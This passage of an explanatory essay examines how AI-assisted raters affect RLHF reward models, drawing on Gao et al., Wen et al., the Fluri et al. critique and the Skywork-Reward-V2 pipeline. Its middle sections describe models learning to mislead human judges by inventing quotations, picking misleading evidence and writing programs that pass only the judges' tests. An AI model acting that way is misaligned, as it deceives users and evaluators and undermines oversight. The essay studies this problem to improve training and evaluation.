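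Suppose other raters also choose the false answer 15.3% of the time, but their mistakes are unrelated to citations. Their reward model scores true answers about 1.7 higher than false ones, with or without a citation. Fewer mistakes would widen that gap, but a language model trained on these scores still has to give true answers to do well.

With the citation-trusting assistant, adding a citation to a false answer is easier for the language model than correcting it, and raises the score by about 3 rather than 2.2. Once the answer has a citation, correcting it does not raise the score further. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the language model to cite something in every answer. If raters then compared its new answers using the same assistant, both answers in every pair would have citations, and raters would choose the false one half the time. An audit of the original labels would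 have given little warning of this, because it would have found them about 85% accurate.

Real reward models are more complicated, and some of the differences make the problem worse. A reward model usually receives only the question and the answer, so it can easily detect a citation but may have no way to tell whether the cited page supports the claim. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits both how much it can exploit the error and how much it can improve.

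Citations are one example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar one, uncritical agreement with users, in which preference data biases the reward and that bias changes the model's behaviour.

### How much scattered error training can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how scattered mistakes in preference labels affect the trained model. They used a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the result. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's output above that of the same model before this training. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

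Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong, but additional errors did more damage when the error rate was already high. Adding 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. When the preferences were completely random, training made the model worse.

The price formula in the previous section has a similar shape, since an improvement in accuracy is worth most when raters are close to guessing. If factual preferences behaved the same way, an assistant that cut raters' error rate from 41% to 26%, roughly what ChatGPT's explanations did for single claims, could improve the final model considerably. Cutting it from 17% to 14% would probably improve the model much less.

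Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of error. One affected all pairs equally, another was more common when two answers were close in quality, and the third came from adding random amounts to the answers' scores. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. But all three were random, and none favoured a recognisable feature such as a citation, so the paper's conclusion that the rate of error matters and the type doesn't is too broad.

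The experiment's training method also gave the language model little chance to exploit a mistake, because the model learned directly from a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model scoring new answers as it changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training tolerates scattered mistakes, but it can't show that training would tolerate an assistant's consistent ones.

### More convincing answers that were no more correct

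In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the kind of exploitation in the citation example. They trained language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without saying which were which.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (units of text often shorter than a word). The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

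The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, although a correct program had to pass all of the problem's tests, an average of 34. This reward correlated better with people's judgements than true correctness did (0.59 against 0.49).

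In all three settings, reinforcement learning made people approve more answers while correctness hardly improved:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
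| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, but not because they tried less. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer or program was correct. These models gave correct answers and programs more often and misled people much less often. Most of the harm in these experiments therefore came from the mismatch between the reward and actual correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

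### What an assistant would need to catch

On QuALITY, the trained model invented supporting quotations and statistics, chose real quotations that supported the wrong answer, and made consistent arguments that contained subtle causal errors. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more often irrelevant or contradictory, which made them easier to reject.

An automatic check like that of DeepMind's fact-checker would catch the invented quotations but not the selective ones. To catch those, the assistant would have to search the passage for evidence against the model's answer. An assistant that trusted citations would do neither check and would probably approve the most misleading arguments.

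On APPS, wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test people wrote for them. In one case, a program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it usually failed a judge's first test, and its clearer structure made the error easier to find. An assistant would need to write harder tests than people do, with unusual or very large inputs, or trace the program's logic when the code is hard to read.

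Training on assisted labels also rewards the language model for passing the assistant's checks. If the assistant always ran the same five extra tests, training could produce programs that pass those five and fail others. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the assistant on answers from the latest version of the language model. Good results on older answers, or on inserted bugs like those McAleese and colleagues used for CriticGPT, wouldn't be enough. Wen and colleagues similarly complain that most work on AI assistance for raters hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

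### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that flaws in the set-up greatly exaggerated the effect.

On QuALITY, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The program cut the passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the language model. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. In their reruns, the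 trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could take in the whole passage and reason step by step. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but went back to using missing and shortened passages, accuracy again stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

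Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check long articles. They also said that shortening text is common in such training, and they stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

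Given the critique, the size of the QuALITY effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. A developer whose reward model has some way to detect false answers should expect a smaller effect. But the failed replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human judges. On the programming task, cut-off problem descriptions affected about a third of the prompts, and Fluri and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The human judgements are still good evidence that people given a few minutes to check answers can get worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to satisfy a reward that doesn't depend on whether its answers are true.

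Assisted labels can depend on evidence that the reward model never receives. A rater with evidence-only assistance may choose an answer because a web page confirms the date it gives. If the reward model doesn't receive that page, it has to predict the rater's choice from the answers alone, and some of the benefit of checking is lost. GopherCite avoided part of this loss because its reward model received the quotation along with the answer. A developer could do the same with the assistant's evidence, but would then have to collect evidence for every answer the reward model scores later.

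### How Skywork used verified preferences

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest detailed example of people using search and AI tools to check preferences. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained reward models on them. About 40% of the pairs involved requests for information and 33% involved code, so many contained something that could be checked.

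People verified only a small share of the preference pairs. For each pair, a language model first wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators corrected these notes. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking, and had to have a language model run the code when correctness depended on it. They could also consult leading AI models, including ones specialised in mathematics or programming, but could not leave the decision to an AI.

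Liu and colleagues called the resulting labels "gold" and used them to guide a much larger set of "silver" labels from language models. They repeated this process eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If it gave the human choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they took eight. Otherwise they took $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs and a probability of 0.9 to one.
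3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The developers combined repeated answers from each model, then combined the models' results.

This produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the developers used automatic checks. They trained a second reward model only on the human-verified labels, then compared both reward models' choices with the existing labels. Language models, again using gold examples, resolved many of the disagreements.

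Instead of paying for a verified label on every pair, this approach lets one careful judgement influence many automatic ones. This spreads the cost of checking over many labels, but a mistake in that judgement can affect many labels too. If an annotator trusted a misleading search result, the same error could appear in both the examples that guide the language models and the reward model that filters the rest.

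### Quality and quantity in the Skywork data

To find out how much the tools mattered, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help. They trained reward models with the results and averaged their scores on several benchmarks:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
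| The same, with AI-written notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators began, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may come only from differences between the sets. The 2.1-point difference between the last two rows is harder to explain that way, and it is the most direct evidence in these studies that helping raters check their preferences improves a reward model.

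We can't tell which kind of help produced the 3.2-point gain, because annotators had search engines, AI opinions and code execution together. The gain could come from evidence, from verdicts, or from spending longer on each pair. The rest of the process also stayed in place, including the automatic labels that the human labels guided, so the gain combines the direct effect of better human labels with their indirect effect through the automatic ones. Some AI mistakes could also raise the score, because the reward model is marked correct for learning an error that the annotators, their AI tools and the benchmark share. One of the benchmarks, RMB, derives its preferred answers from GPT-4's ratings, which people then verified.

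On an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, filtering pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotation added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples also improved their labels.

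This result and the finding by Gao and colleagues that training helps even when 45% of preferences are wrong can both be true, because the starting models differed. Gao and colleagues started from a model that had never learned from preferences, whereas Skywork started from a reward model trained on good data, so noisy labels could add less. Much of the public data also came from AI judges, whose mistakes are probably more consistent than the random errors in Gao's experiments.

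Another result fits that explanation. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs they had discarded and added them back, scores improved, from 85.8 to 88.6 for the largest model trained on the full data. Reversing random labels would only produce more random labels, so the gain suggests that the discarded labels were wrong more often than right, at least by the standards of these benchmarks. The researchers didn't check the reversed labels, and they warn that not every discarded pair was wrong.

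The finished reward model also did much better than earlier versions on tests related to factual checking. It scored 84.6 on the factuality part of RewardBench v2, compared with 69.9 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. On pairs where the worse answer had the better style, it was 86.5% accurate, compared with 49.3% for another earlier version. The style result is encouraging because polished style is one of the features that mislead unaided raters. But the new model also had far more training data, and Liu and colleagues attribute the factuality gain to the amount and richness of that data, not specifically to search.

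### The missing comparison at equal cost

Skywork's three sets of labels were comparable in content, not in cost. If the full procedure took ten times as long per pair, the same money could have bought ten times as many unaided labels. A test of whether assistance is worth buying would give each method the same budget, for example $100,000 with raters earning $14 an hour:

| Labels | Cost of a pair | Pairs for $100,000 |
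|---|---|---|
| Unaided impressions, 1 minute each | $0.23 | About 429,000 |
| Assisted labels, 5 minutes each plus $0.38 for the assistant | $1.55 | About 65,000 |
| Fully verified labels, 14 minutes each | $3.27 | About 31,000 |

The times are assumptions that a pilot study would have to replace with measurements. The developer would train one reward model on each set, all from the same starting point, and then use each reward model to train a language model. The developer could spend a fourth budget on a small verified set that guides automatic labels, as Skywork's did.

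Comparing only the reward models would take fewer resources but be less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that once a reward model scored around 80 on the original RewardBench, higher scores often brought no improvement on other benchmarks. They also cite research in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even inversely with results after further training. A reward model can also do well on ordinary answers but fail on the unusual ones that a language model produces when trained to score highly. In the citation example, the reward model would look fairly accurate until the language model started citing something in every answer.

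Evaluators should therefore check the models' answers without the assistant that helped with the labels. At several points during training, they should count false claims and citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, because an error that training exploits should become more common as training continues. Raters' approval shouldn't be the main measure, because it can rise without answers becoming more correct, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

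Neither Skywork's experiments nor OpenAI's work on CriticGPT tested whether assisted labels improve the trained model more than spending the same money on additional unaided labels. McAleese and colleagues wanted to compare final models trained with and without critiques but couldn't afford to. Even that test would have shown only whether critiques help.

A simulation could answer part of the question without hiring raters. Using the method of Gao and colleagues, a researcher could corrupt 15% of the preferences at random in one dataset and the same share in another by favouring false answers with citations. Training a reward model on each dataset, and then a language model with each reward model, would show how much more damage the consistent error does. The result would apply only to the error the researcher chose to insert, though, and a real assistant may pass on errors to raters that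 nobody thought to simulate.
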